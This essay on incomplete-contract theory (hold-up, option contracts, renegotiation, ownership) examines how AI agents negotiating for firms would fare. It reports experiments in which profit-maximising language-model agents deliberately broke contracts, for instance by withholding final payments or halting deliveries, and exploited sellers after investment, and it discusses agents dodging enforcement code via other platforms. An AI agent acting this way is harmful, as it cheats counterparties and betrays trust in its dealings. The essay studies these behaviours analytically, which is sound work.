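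The third premise has caused the most dispute. Suppose the data company presents a working method and the retailer declines it, pretending it is useless. Both know that $10,000 of value will be lost unless they make a new deal. If they split that value equally, the retailer pays $5,000 instead of $7,000.

The data company expects this. At $5,000, a thorough search earns it $1,000 on average and a quick one earns $1,500, so it searches quickly, and the expected total falls from $5,000 to $3,000. If the agents had been able to describe the method, the contract could have required its transfer for $7,000, and the retailer would have gained nothing by pretending. Tirole shows that in a setting like this one, where the two sides bargain as equals and neither can be made to pay large penalties, no contract can secure the researcher more than half of the value, even if it brings in a third party.

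With more complicated goods, the result can be worse. In 1999, the economist Ilya Segal and, separately, Hart and Moore published models with a vast number of possible goods, only one of which will turn out to be right. According to Maskin, contracts in these models achieve nothing once the parties can renegotiate. Hart and Moore's paper, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, was partly an answer to Maskin and Tirole.

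Other economists have questioned how these models treat bargaining. Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, argue that Hart and Moore implicitly assume that one party can extort money by threatening an action that would hurt both. They show that without that assumption, a simple contract that gives the buyer an option to purchase is fully efficient, however complex the setting. *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* finds that an efficient equilibrium generally exists when one party sets the terms of trade and the other has an option to trade on those terms that never expires, although there are other equilibria too.

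Much depends on whether parties carry out threats when doing so would hurt them. A person might well back down, but a principal could instruct an AI agent never to. If the other side could verify that instruction, the agent's extortion threats would be more believable. In that respect, AI agents may fit Hart and Moore's pessimistic model better than people do.

Maskin and Tirole see no obvious reason why rational parties could not forbid themselves to renegotiate. The parties could register their contract publicly and include a clause that lets either of them collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second contract. If they then signed a second contract, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain by reporting it. Maskin and Tirole credit Hart with noticing that the parties could get around this by routing the new deal through a middleman.

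AI agents could protect the original contract by putting its terms into a program that nobody can alter, but this would not prevent them from making a second contract. The retailer's agent could decline the method on one platform and buy it for $5,000 on another a few seconds later, through a wallet with no visible link to the retailer. A single platform that handled all the parties' dealings could stop this. Better models alone could not, and they might find such workarounds faster.

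Maskin's other defence relies on a dislike of risk. A challenge game must penalise a party that makes a false challenge. If the penalty goes to the other party, that party may make a valid challenge fail to collect it. If it goes to an outsider, the two parties have a reason to cancel it and share the money. Maskin therefore replaces the penalty with a coin toss, in which the challenger either pays the other party a large sum or receives the same sum from it. The toss is worth nothing on average to the other party, so it gives that party no reason to make a valid challenge fail, but a challenger that dislikes risk will want to avoid it.

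The trick works on a person who would dread losing $50,000, but not on an agent instructed to maximise expected profit, because such an agent is indifferent to a fair coin toss. A large firm with thousands of contracts would hardly mind the risk either. AI agents may therefore weaken this part of the argument, even as they improve forecasts.

### Leaving terms vague on purpose

Even parties that could write a more precise contract often choose not to. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes an explanation by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, who separate the cost of drafting terms beforehand from the cost of proving a breach afterwards. Even a tiny drafting cost can make it best to use coarse terms, which allow a range of actions without distinguishing between them.

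Each increase in a contract's precision requires more rules than the last and is less useful. A contract with ten grades of quality needs rules to distinguish each grade from every other, which means covering 45 pairs. An eleventh grade adds ten more pairs but changes the price only slightly, and only for work close to that grade.

Suppose that with n grades the parties lose $5,000/n² because the price does not quite match the quality, and that the contract needs a rule for each pair of grades, each costing $1 to write. The best number of grades is then ten, with a loss of $50 and a drafting cost of $45. If AI agents cut the cost per rule by a factor of 10,000, to a hundredth of a cent, the best number of grades rises only tenfold, to 100.

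Costs of proof work differently, because the parties pay only to verify what happens. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry find that these costs, however large, do not make coarse terms optimal. Rinehart expects cheap drafting by AI to make contracts more complete but doubts that they will become fully complete. The number of contingencies may be too large to compute, and courts may not accept an agent's logs or explanations as evidence. Rinehart also suspects that US courts would throw out contracts negotiated by AI agents, because state laws bar non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for others. This seems too pessimistic for trade between firms, which are free to draft their own contracts.

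A vague contract can also let the parties leave some decisions until they know more. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) treats a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties promise not to consider any outcome that is missing from the list, and they are free to bargain later over the ones it includes. The data company and the retailer might rule out any price above $9,000 and any delivery after June, then settle the details once they have seen the files.

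A specific clause can also make later renegotiation harder, and Klein reports an argument by Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart that parties may leave gaps deliberately for this reason. If the contract awards the data company an extra $500 when files arrive late, its agent may insist on a similar sum when they arrive damaged, and the retailer's agent may reply that the contract would have covered damage if it deserved payment. Language models may be prone to this as well. In CT-Bench, they often turned down useful trades, citing a contract that did not cover what they needed.

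### Default rules, standards and shared norms

When a contract leaves out a term, the law often supplies one. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, if the parties meant to make a contract but did not agree on a price, the buyer owes a reasonable one. A platform for AI agents could have its own default rules, for example that the two sides share the cost of any work that a new regulation makes useless. Such rules save the agents from drafting ordinary terms, but they help less with events that nobody expected, because the people who write the rules must also foresee the type of problem.

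A standard such as "reasonable care" can cover events that nobody foresaw, because the enforcer decides afterwards what it means. The parties do less work when drafting the contract but more if there is a dispute. They also need an enforcer with judgement, such as a court or perhaps a judge model.

People often fill gaps in a contract without any enforcer, because they share an understanding of what a decent partner would do. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. Nobody mentioned the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the job. An AI system that responds only to its stated reward has no access to those terms, and the paper proposes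 research into building systems that can use them.

Language models can fill some of these gaps because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. A current model would certainly advise walking around a vase that stood in the way, for example. But a model that knows a norm may still violate it when its instructions conflict with it. Two agents may also fill the same gap differently, each in a way that favors its own principal.

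An agent can instead stop and ask. Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open design question when an AI agent should fill a gap in its user's stated preferences and when it should defer to a person. Asking makes sense when a regulator's order could cost thousands of dollars. But if agents ask about every small gap, their principals end up doing the negotiating themselves.

The review *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* argues that legal enforcement alone cannot secure all the gains from cooperation. It describes parties who write simple contracts, renegotiate once they know more, and rely on reputation, repeated dealing and norms of reciprocity to keep each other honest.

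### Negotiating under uncertainty in ContractSim

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tests how well language models write contracts for an uncertain future and how faithfully they keep them. In the main version of its game, ContractSim, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The game lasts 11 weeks, with six for payments and five for cooking and delivery.

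Two of the six environments had no uncertainty, two had a little and two had a lot. In the most uncertain ones, mozzarella cost either $1 or $3, the caterer might receive only half of the ingredients it had paid for, and up to two units of each ingredient could spoil in a week. Only the caterer knew these odds. The caterer and the customer negotiated in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds, and a separate model translated the result into prices, quantities, payments and fallback clauses.

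Three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, played both roles in all nine pairings. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. The models included no fallback clauses without being prompted, such as a right to substitute one dish for another, to make up a missed delivery the next week, or to deduct its value from the next payment.

This did little harm when the future was predictable. In the four environments with little or no uncertainty, every pairing reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. In one of the two highly uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings did, while in the other, where the customer valued the food more highly, seven did. Across all environments, about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal.

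A simple bargaining program generally found better contracts than the models did. It started with a high target, lowered it as the deadline approached, and accepted any offer that met the current target. Like the models, the program lacked the other side's private information, so secrecy alone cannot explain the models' poor results. Many of the models' mistakes were basic. Depending on the model, between 11% and 31% of the caterers' proposals were not feasible, and models in both roles often passed over a better offer before accepting a worse one.

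These results bear on the premise that parties can foresee their payoffs. The models often misjudged what a contract would be worth to them, even though nothing in the game was truly unforeseen and the caterer had the exact odds of every price rise and shortage. It would be optimistic to assume that the same models could put reliable odds on the effects of events they cannot describe.

When Sajja and colleagues told the models to consider fallback clauses, the models added them. The clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil, although calculations showed that well-chosen ones could have made both sides better off. Language models can write a clause easily but seem to find it harder to work out which clause the situation needs.

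### Breaking contracts in ContractSim

Sajja and colleagues tested how the models kept contracts by giving them 180 ready-made ones that fixed every price, delivery and payment. The partner was a program that kept its side of the deal until it detected a breach, then stopped trading. Breach carried no other penalty, and neither side could renegotiate. The researchers instructed the models only to maximise their own gains.

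As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the food. This is what backward reasoning predicts, as with the retailer that has its files and no reason to pay. It earned the model about $22 more than an honest customer, on an average of $344. The models broke contracts less often as caterers:

| Caterer | Broke the contract first | Average profit |
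|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 42% of games | $53.90 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 29% | $54.70 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 16% | $40.70 |
| **Honest program** | 3% | $49.00 |

The honest program failed only when it could not deliver. One Claude caterer deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, about 94% of the breaches by customers looked deliberate, compared with 56% of those by caterers.

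In the uncertain environments, the models broke contracts about as often when the chance of being able to fulfil them was 95% as when it was 55%, and fallback clauses made little difference. The breaches were therefore not caused by difficult terms. Drafting better terms may do little to secure cooperation, because a clause that excuses an honest shortage does not stop a customer from withholding the last payment by choice.

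A single added instruction had much more effect. Sajja and colleagues told the models either to avoid breaking the contract first, or that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached. The rate of breach fell to between 3% and 13%, but profits fell too. With both instructions, customers earned about as much as the honest program did, and caterers earned substantially less. This suggests that the models were not very good at making money honestly from an uncertain business.

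So the models could follow the norm of keeping contracts, but did not do so by default when told to maximise their gains. Each principal must therefore choose whether to instruct its agent to keep contracts, and it profits from leaving that instruction out as long as breach has no consequences. The other side usually cannot see the agent's instructions, so it cannot tell an honest agent from one that will keep the last payment.

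The models were much better at protecting themselves. Against a partner that broke the contract from the start, they stopped cooperating in at least 89% of the games in which they had reason to, although Claude reacted slowly when playing the caterer and lost an average of $19.60. The models also bargained poorly and often broke the contract in versions of the game about hotel cleaning and AI hosting.

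## Hold-up, or bargaining after one side has invested

In ContractSim, an agent could break its contract but not renegotiate it. Outside such games, two parties can usually replace their agreement with a new one. This helps when circumstances have changed, but it is dangerous for a party that has already paid for something worth much less with any other partner, which economists call a relationship-specific investment. The other party can then demand better terms, a problem known as hold-up, because the investor has already spent the money and has no better alternative.

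An American case shows how hard hold-up is to recognise. The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 a season plus two cents per salmon, and shipped them to its cannery in Alaska. Once there, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents, and the company agreed. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) describes two readings of the dispute. The fishermen may have found conditions worse than they expected, since they apparently distrusted the company's reused nets. Or they may have realised that the company could not easily replace them so far north. One court upheld the new wage, a higher court reversed that decision in 1902, and later research found evidence for both readings.

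AI agents can get into the same position. The data company might spend weeks training a labelling model on the retailer's product lines and its customers' slang. The model would be little use to anyone else, and the retailer's agent would know it.

### Why the seller does not invest

Suppose a seller can adapt a unit of equipment to one buyer's needs. Adapting it costs the seller $8,000 and raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, creating a surplus of $4,000. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. Both parties can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but neither can prove it to a court, so the buyer cannot simply contract to pay for the adaptation. If the buyer paid the $8,000 in advance, the seller could keep the money and deliver an ordinary unit.

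Suppose there is no contract, and the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt the unit. A seller that has spent 8 on adapting it will accept an offer of 1, because it then loses 7 instead of 8. But the buyer would also offer 1 for an ordinary unit, which the seller can supply without spending the 8. So the seller does not adapt the unit, and the deal creates 10 instead of 14.

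The seller doesn't adapt even if the two sides split the unit's value equally. It would get 11 for an adapted unit and 5 for an ordinary one, so it would spend 8 to gain 6. Adapting would be worthwhile only if the seller got more than two thirds of the value. If the seller could name the price, it would keep the whole 12 that adapting adds to the unit's value, so it would adapt.

An equal split would also be enough if adapting cost less than 6. AI may make some kinds of adaptation very cheap, such as writing software to read a customer's files, and sellers that can count on half the gain would then often invest without any protection. But if the buyer names the price, the seller gets none of the gain and would lose money even if adapting cost only 1.

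Sometimes both sides can invest. Holden and Malani imagine Apple buying phone glass from Corning. Apple can spend $5 to raise the glass's value to it from $32 to $40, and Corning can spend $5 to cut its production cost from $16 to $10. If they split the gains equally afterwards, Apple gets back only $4 of its $5 and Corning only $3, so neither invests. The deal then creates $16 instead of the $20 it would have created, after investment costs, if both had invested.

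### Fixed prices and options

Now suppose the buyer and the seller sign a contract before the seller decides whether to adapt. A fixed price of 15 does not help. The seller would get 15 whatever it delivers, so it would not spend the 8 to adapt. The buyer foresees that it would pay 15 for a unit worth 10, and refuses to sign. It would sign at a fixed price of 9, but the seller still wouldn't adapt.

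An option gives the buyer the right to buy at 15 without obliging it to. In the strict version, if the buyer does not use the option, no sale can ever take place. The buyer will pay 15 for an adapted unit, which is worth 22 to it, but not for an unadapted one, which is worth 10. The seller therefore earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise, so it adapts, and each side ends with 7. The enforcer only has to see whether the buyer used the option, not whether the seller adapted the unit, because the buyer gains from using the option only if the seller adapted.

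The option price has to meet three conditions:

- It must be below the adapted value of 22, or the buyer will never buy.
- It must be above the unadapted value of 10, or the buyer will buy an ordinary unit too and the seller has no reason to adapt.
- It must be above the cost of 8, or the seller will lose money by adapting.

The condition is max(L, c) < K < H, where c is the cost, L and H are the unit's values without and with adaptation, and K is the option price. Here, any price between 10 and 22 satisfies it.

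Both sides will sign at only some of the prices in this range. A buyer that can name the price gets about 10 without a contract but only 7 with an option at 15, so it would prefer no contract. With such a buyer, both sides gain only if the option price is between 10 and 12. If the two sides would split the value equally without a contract, at 5 each, the range is 13 to 17.

The option fails if the buyer can decline it and then make a new offer. Once the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer lets the option lapse and offers 1, which the seller accepts to avoid losing the full 8. The buyer ends with 21 instead of 7. The seller foresees this and does not adapt, just as if there were no contract. The table shows each outcome, with the seller's gain first.

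| | Seller adapts | Seller does not adapt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract, buyer offers 1** | −7, 21 | 1, 9 | No adaptation |
| **Fixed price of 15** | 7, 7 | 15, −5 | Buyer refuses to sign |
| **Strict option at 15** | 7, 7 | 0, 0 | Seller adapts |
| **Renegotiable option at 15** | −7, 21 | 1, 9 | No adaptation |

### Who benefits from the investment

Renegotiation does much less damage when the investment benefits the investor itself. Suppose the seller's investment of 8 cuts its own production cost from 12 to 0, and the unit is worth 22 to the buyer either way. With no contract and an equal split, investing again gains the seller only 6 before subtracting the 8 it spends. But under a contract to sell at 15, the seller earns 3 if it does not invest and 7, after subtracting the investment, if it does. The buyer can still ask for a lower price, but the seller can refuse, deliver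 the unit and collect 15.

Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) proved a general result of this kind in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*. If a court can verify delivery, a contract can protect such investments simply by letting the seller decide whether to deliver and making the payment depend on that decision. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) showed that ordinary remedies for breach of contract can also protect them.

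The right to deliver at 15 does not help a seller whose investment benefits the buyer, because the seller collects the same 15 for an ordinary unit. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call an investment cooperative if it benefits the other party and selfish if it benefits the investor. They find that a contract has no value for cooperative investments if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. The seller benefits from its investment only through its share in later bargaining, and a contract that settles the sale leaves less to bargain over. With an equal split, the seller receives 6 of the extra 12 without a contract and none of it when a contract fixes the price.

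In *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, Edlin and Benjamin Hermalin consider an agent that improves an asset worth more to the principal than to the agent. The work may also make the asset more valuable for the agent to keep, which strengthens the agent's position in bargaining. Option contracts succeed if this effect outweighs the hold-up.

A data company that speeds up its own labelling is making a selfish investment, which an ordinary contract protects well enough. If the company learns a retailer's slang to make the labels more useful to that retailer, it is making a cooperative investment, which is harder for a contract to protect. Much of the work that service agents do to suit a particular customer is probably cooperative.

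### Options that stay open

The renegotiable option failed partly because of the order of moves. The buyer first gave up its right to buy at 15, and the seller then had to take 1 or nothing. If the option stays open while the two sides bargain, the seller can turn down the offer of 1 and wait, because the buyer would still rather pay 15 for a unit worth 22 than go without. Lyon and Rasmusen make this point in *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* (2004).

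Watson and Wignall (2010), in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, find that whether an option can secure the right investment can depend on who completes the trade. In one of their examples, a design firm creates a logo and the client decides whether to put it on its website. An option can secure the right investment in this case, even though the benefit goes to the client and the parties can renegotiate. In another example, an advertising agency designs a poster and also decides whether to put it up. The agency can never get more than its usual bargaining share of the poster's value, so an option cannot secure the right investment.

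But if the option never expires, the buyer can wait too. Watson and Wignall show that the same contract can then have two equilibria. In one, the buyer uses the option immediately. In the other, the buyer holds out because it expects the seller to give in, and the seller gives in because it expects the buyer to keep holding out.

Suppose the two sides bargain as equals and delay costs them little. A seller with an ordinary unit then expects to sell it for 5, half of its value, because the buyer would not use an option to buy it at 15. If the buyer uses the option on adapted units, the seller earns 7 by adapting, more than the 5 from an ordinary unit. If the buyer holds out and pushes the price down to 11, the seller earns only 3 by adapting, so it does not adapt. *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* makes use of this ambiguity, since the parties can expect the good outcome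 if the seller has invested and the bad one if it has not.

Watson and Wignall also give a contract that removes the bad equilibrium. The option price falls over time, slowly enough that the buyer always does better to buy now than to wait for the next reduction, until it reaches a level at which the buyer would certainly buy. A buyer who reasons backward from that point has no reason to hold out earlier. This schedule would be easy to write into a program that moves funds, but the parties would need a good idea of the unit's value and of how much the buyer loses by waiting.

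### The same contracts with people and with AI agents

People do better under a renegotiable option than this reasoning suggests. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports an experiment with 960 participants in which the investment benefited the other party. In October 2026, Yao, Yang and colleagues gave the same game to AI agents in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. Both experiments used the values 8, 10, 22 and 15, in euros for the people and in thousands of dollars for the agents.

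Yao and colleagues wrote 96 business scenarios, such as one in which a seller could fit a water treatment unit to an aquarium's tanks, and tripled all the amounts in half of them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, and each was told to maximise its own principal's profit. In the three pairings, Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to another copy of Sol. Each pairing played every scenario under five sets of rules, for a total of 1,440 games. The table shows how often both parties took part and the seller invested.

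| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 41.5% | 0% |
| **No contract, 15 mentioned as a common price** | – | 0% |
| **Fixed price of 15** | 23.4% | 0% |
| **Strict option at 15** | 90.9% | 100% |
| **Renegotiable option at 15** | 67.2% | 0% |

All three pairings of agents gave identical results. Under the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign, so the agents lost even the 10 that an ordinary unit would have created. Under the renegotiable option, both sides always signed, and the buyer then let the option lapse and bought an ordinary unit for almost nothing. One Opus seller explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

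The sellers were right to be pessimistic. No seller adapted the unit under the renegotiable option, so the games could not show how a buyer would have treated one that did. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had adapted the unit, and asked what they would do. Every buyer offered either nothing or $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 ($66,000 in the tripled scenarios). No buyer used the renegotiable option. A seller that accepted these offers would have lost almost the entire cost of adapting.

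The instruction to maximise profit does not seem to explain this. In another 1,152 games, half of the agents did not have that instruction, and the investment rates were the same. They were 100% under the strict option and zero under the renegotiable one and with no contract. But agents without the instruction still acted as a company's sales or procurement agent, under rules that stated every payoff in money. A better test of whether agents can show restraint would be to tell them to deal fairly. In ContractSim, adding one instruction to keep contracts had a large effect.

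The models might also have been repeating a textbook answer, because hold-up is a standard topic and options are a standard remedy. To check this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the right answer changed too. In one version, the option price was 10, and the unit was worth 14 without adaptation and 42 with it. The buyer would use the option either way, so adapting would only cost the seller money. None of the 48 sellers in games of this type adapted. In another type, adapting would have secured the sale at a loss. No seller adapted there either, but most of these games ended at the signing stage. Only nine reached the decision about whether to adapt, all with Opus as the seller.

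A separate test had the AI agent invest as a buyer and deal with a pricing program. In one scenario, a film studio could build equipment docks at four levels:

| | Value of the deal | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| **Level 1** | 145 | 15 | 130 |
| **Level 2** | 167.5 | 30 | 137.5 |
| **Level 3** | 172.5 | 45 | 127.5 |

If the program names the price, it takes all but 0.5 of the value, so the studio should build nothing. If the studio's agent names the price, it can pay 0.5 and should choose level 2. Opus and Sol chose the best level in all 768 of their decisions. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much worse when they named the price. They could have earned 137 on average, but Haiku earned 32 less than that and Luna 89 less, mostly because they offered far more than the lowest price the program would have accepted.

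The experiment is strong evidence about a narrow situation. The parties met only once, and repeated dealing might restrain the buyers. They also could not discuss terms and knew every payoff exactly. Only two models played the contract games, and Opus never played itself. Under the agents' rules, a buyer who declined the option could not return to it, so the results do not show what would happen if the option stayed open. The human figures come from a different laboratory procedure, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 67 percentage points.

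### The contract price as a reference point

Concern for fairness can explain why some people invest without a contract, but not why more people invest under a renegotiable option. In both cases, the buyer is free to set the price after the investment. A person who cares about the other side's income should therefore behave the same way in both.

Hoppe and Schmitz instead draw on Hart and Moore's theory in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). In this theory, a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to, and a party that gets less will "shade", or perform less well than it could. In the hold-up game, a seller that has adapted the unit may feel that the contract entitles it to 15, and may reject an offer of 1 even at its own expense. A buyer that expects this, or that feels bound by the price itself, will use the option.

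Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, tested the idea directly. A buyer and a seller agreed on a price for delivery on Wednesday. If Wednesday turned out to be the wrong day, the seller could offer to change it for an extra charge. In a second version, the pair had no earlier contract but started from the same price and had the same amounts to gain or lose. Sellers with a contract asked for extra charges 45% lower than sellers without one, and their buyers were more likely to reject a charge of any given size. Hart and Moore had expected contracts to have more influence when sellers had competed for them, but Bartling and Schmidt found no sign of this.

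The AI agents in the hold-up game showed no sign of such an effect, whether the 15 was an option price or just a figure in the background. They therefore lack a protection that people have, but they could also avoid a drawback of flexible contracts. In Hart and Moore's theory, these contracts give the parties more to feel shortchanged about, and parties who feel shortchanged put in less effort. Agents that don't react this way could leave more terms open without reducing effort, at least when neither side has made an investment that the other can exploit.

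A principal could also try to reproduce the human reaction by instructing its agent. Suppose the seller's agent has orders to reject any offer below 15 for an adapted unit, and the buyer can verify this. The buyer's best choice is then to use the option, so the seller can safely adapt. But the buyer's principal could likewise order its agent never to pay more than 1. If both principals gave such orders, there would be no sale, so each would want to be the first to show the other its orders.

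### Using code to rule out a new deal

The strict option is the obvious choice for two agents that only maximise profit, but something has to stop them from trading once the option has lapsed. An ordinary contract is poorly suited to this. Holden and Malani report that American courts do not uphold clauses that forbid all later changes, and are reluctant to enforce penalties larger than the actual loss. The parties may not want the clause enforced either, because once the buyer has let the option lapse, a unit worth 22 sits unused and both sides gain if they ignore the clause and agree on a price.

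Holden and Malani propose putting the penalty into a program on a blockchain. Applied to the option at 15, it would work roughly like this:

1. When the parties sign, the buyer locks a sum of money in the program.
2. If the buyer uses the option, the program passes 15 to the seller and releases the rest.
3. If the buyer lets the option lapse and the program then detects another deal between the two, it sends the locked money to random accounts and publishes the keys to them, so that anyone can take it.

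The money goes to strangers so that neither party can profit from triggering the penalty and the two cannot agree to share it. A court could not reverse the transfer but could order the seller to compensate the buyer, in which case the program could be written to raise the penalty by the same amount. The locked sum must exceed 15, the most a buyer could save by forcing the price down to zero. A buyer that cannot lock up this much leaves the seller exposed to hold-up. In a later version with the same title, Holden and Malani (2021) argue that courts may let sophisticated parties use such code to bind themselves in advance.

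The program can work without information on whether the seller adapted the unit, but it needs a record of every deal between the parties. Otherwise, the buyer can get around the program by offering to use the option at 15 only if the seller also sells it something else for 14 less than the usual price. Holden and Malani suggest giving the program access to both parties' accounts and messages, and treating any second sale as a breach. They acknowledge that this would also block honest business. A rule against only second sales at a lower price would block less of it, but would still penalize a seller who charged less because its costs had really fallen.

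AI agents would be easier to monitor than people in one respect, because a platform can record everything they write to each other there. But they could make the second deal on another platform, or their principals could make it by phone. The method for spotting fake reviews has the same weakness. Code can therefore do a lot to enforce a strict option on a platform that handles all of the parties' business, but much less in an open market.

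### The cost of a contract that nobody can change

Even if the code works perfectly, the parties may regret using it. Suppose the buyer's plans change after the seller has adapted the unit, so that the unit is worth only 14 to the buyer. The buyer won't pay 15, and the program prevents any other price. The sale falls through, so the buyer never gets the 14 in value and the seller has spent 8 for nothing.

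If this happens with probability q, the strict option creates 14 − 22q on average. With no contract, the seller does not adapt and the deal creates 10, assuming the change of plans doesn't affect the value of an ordinary unit. The strict option is better only if q is below about 18%. A lower price makes the option safer. At a price of 13, the seller would still want to adapt, and the buyer would still buy after its plans changed.

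Holden and Malani advise parties to rule out renegotiation only if they expect to lose more from hold-up than from inflexibility. For people, a renegotiable option may be a reasonable compromise, since two thirds of the pairs in Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment invested under it. It offers no protection for agents like those that Yao and colleagues tested, so the case for a rigid contract is stronger for them. But a rigid contract also makes an agent's mistakes harder to undo. Holden and Malani give the example of a party that accidentally sends a draft of its final offer. The program cannot let that party withdraw the draft without letting everyone else withdraw their offers too.

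A contract can also control how the parties renegotiate instead of forbidding it. In the Apple and Corning example, the contract gives Corning the right to demand a standard deal, in which it supplies five sixths of the glass for $23.33. Apple may make one final offer of a different deal. If Corning invests, its cost per unit falls by $6, so it saves $5 on the standard deal, which just covers its investment. A slightly larger standard deal would make investing clearly worthwhile.

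Apple then offers $25 for all of the glass, which leaves Corning exactly as well off as the standard deal would. Apple keeps everything above that, including the full $8 from its own investment, so it invests too, and the deal creates the full $20. The program only has to penalise Apple if it refuses the standard deal or makes a second offer. The parties can still adjust the quantity under this design, but they need to know the costs and values in advance. Each investment in the example also benefits the party that makes it, so the design does not solve the problem of a seller who adapts a unit for someone else.

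The parties could also let an arbitrator approve changes to an otherwise rigid contract. This works if the arbitrator can verify the reason for a change, such as a regulator's published order. If the buyer only says that its plans have changed, the arbitrator has to decide whether that is true or the buyer just wants a lower price, much as the courts had to judge the fishermen's demand in Alaska.

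## Ownership and control when the contract is silent

Options and penalties work only if somebody enforces them. Parties can also protect an investment by choosing who owns the asset it improves. This is the central idea of property-rights theory, which Grossman and Hart set out in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). Hart and Moore extended it to many parties and assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). In their theory, the owner of an asset is whoever holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to make any decision about the asset that the contract doesn't cover, including the right to stop anyone else from using it.

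### How ownership changes who invests

The argument has five premises:

1. No contract can pay for the investment directly, and the contract leaves some later uses of the asset open.
2. In those cases, the owner decides.
3. After investing, the parties bargain and always agree on the best use of the asset. Ownership therefore changes how they divide the gains, but not what they do with the asset.
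4. Each party's share depends on its outside option. The owner has a better one, because it can leave and take the asset with it.
5. The parties foresee all this, so each invests only if its own share of the gain covers its cost.

If the premises hold, ownership should go to the side whose investment will add more value because it owns the asset. A payment on signing can compensate the other side.

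In the hold-up game, a seller could spend 8 to raise a unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22. With an equal split, it would get 11 for an adapted unit and 5 for an ordinary one, so it didn't adapt. Now suppose that another customer would pay x for an adapted unit and nothing for an ordinary one. If the seller owns the unit, it can fall back on this sale, and the two sides split only what their own deal adds to it. The seller receives

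x + (22 − x)/2 = 11 + x/2.

After paying the 8, the seller has 3 + x/2, compared with 5 from an ordinary unit, so it adapts if x is at least 4. If x is 6, the seller ends with 6 and the buyer with 8, both more than the 5 each would get from an ordinary unit. The other customer never buys anything. If the buyer owned the unit, the seller could not offer it to anyone else and would not adapt it.

Ownership can change the seller's decision to invest only if the investment also improves its outside option. If the other customer would pay 6 for either kind of unit, the seller would get 14 for an adapted unit and 8 for an ordinary one. Adapting would still bring in only 6 more, so ownership would make the seller richer without changing its decision.

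Seller ownership also has a drawback. Suppose the buyer can spend 5 on preparing its own systems, which makes either kind of unit worth 8 more to it. If the seller owns the unit, these preparations are useless to the buyer when talks fail, so the buyer gets only half of the 8. That is 4, less than the 5 it would spend, so it doesn't prepare. If the buyer owned the unit and could get 3 of the 8 without the seller's help, it would get those 3 plus half of the remaining 5, or 5.5 in total, and it would prepare. But the seller then couldn't sell the unit to anyone else and would not adapt.

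| | Seller adapts | Buyer prepares | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller owns the unit** | Yes | No | 14 |
| **Buyer owns the unit** | No | Yes | 13 |
| **Ideal** | Yes | Yes | 17 |

Here the seller should own the unit, although the parties still miss out on a gain of 3. If the buyer's preparations instead cost 7 and added 13, buyer ownership would create 16 in value, so the buyer should own the unit.

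These results depend on how the parties bargain. The AI buyers in the experiment by Yao and colleagues offered almost nothing for an adapted unit. With such a buyer, the seller gets only what the other customer would pay, so it adapts only if x is at least 8, the full cost. The formula also assumes that the outside option improves the seller's position while talks continue, as when a data company rents its model to others in the meantime. If the seller must end the talks to use the option, its threat to sell for 4 is not credible, because half the value is 11. The seller would then adapt only if x were at least 13. *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers?* (De Meza and Lockwood, 1998) shows that under this kind of bargaining, owning an asset can weaken a party's incentive to invest.

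### Complementary assets and indispensable parties

Hart and Moore derived rules for who should own which assets. Two assets are strictly complementary if neither is any use without the other, and one party should then own both. If the unit runs only with certain software and the buyer owns that software, the seller cannot sell the unit elsewhere and so does not adapt it. The buyer gains no protection, because the software is useless without the unit. If the assets work equally well apart, each should belong to the party that uses it.

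A party is indispensable to an asset if nobody else can benefit from the asset without that party's cooperation. The indispensable party should own the asset. Anyone else who owned it would still have to bargain with that party, so ownership would not improve the owner's position. If both parties are indispensable, who owns the asset makes no difference to what they invest.

Giving two parties a veto over the same asset is usually a mistake, because neither can use the asset when they can't agree. A dataset that opens only with both parties' keys is well protected against theft, but either party can withhold its key to demand better terms from the other.

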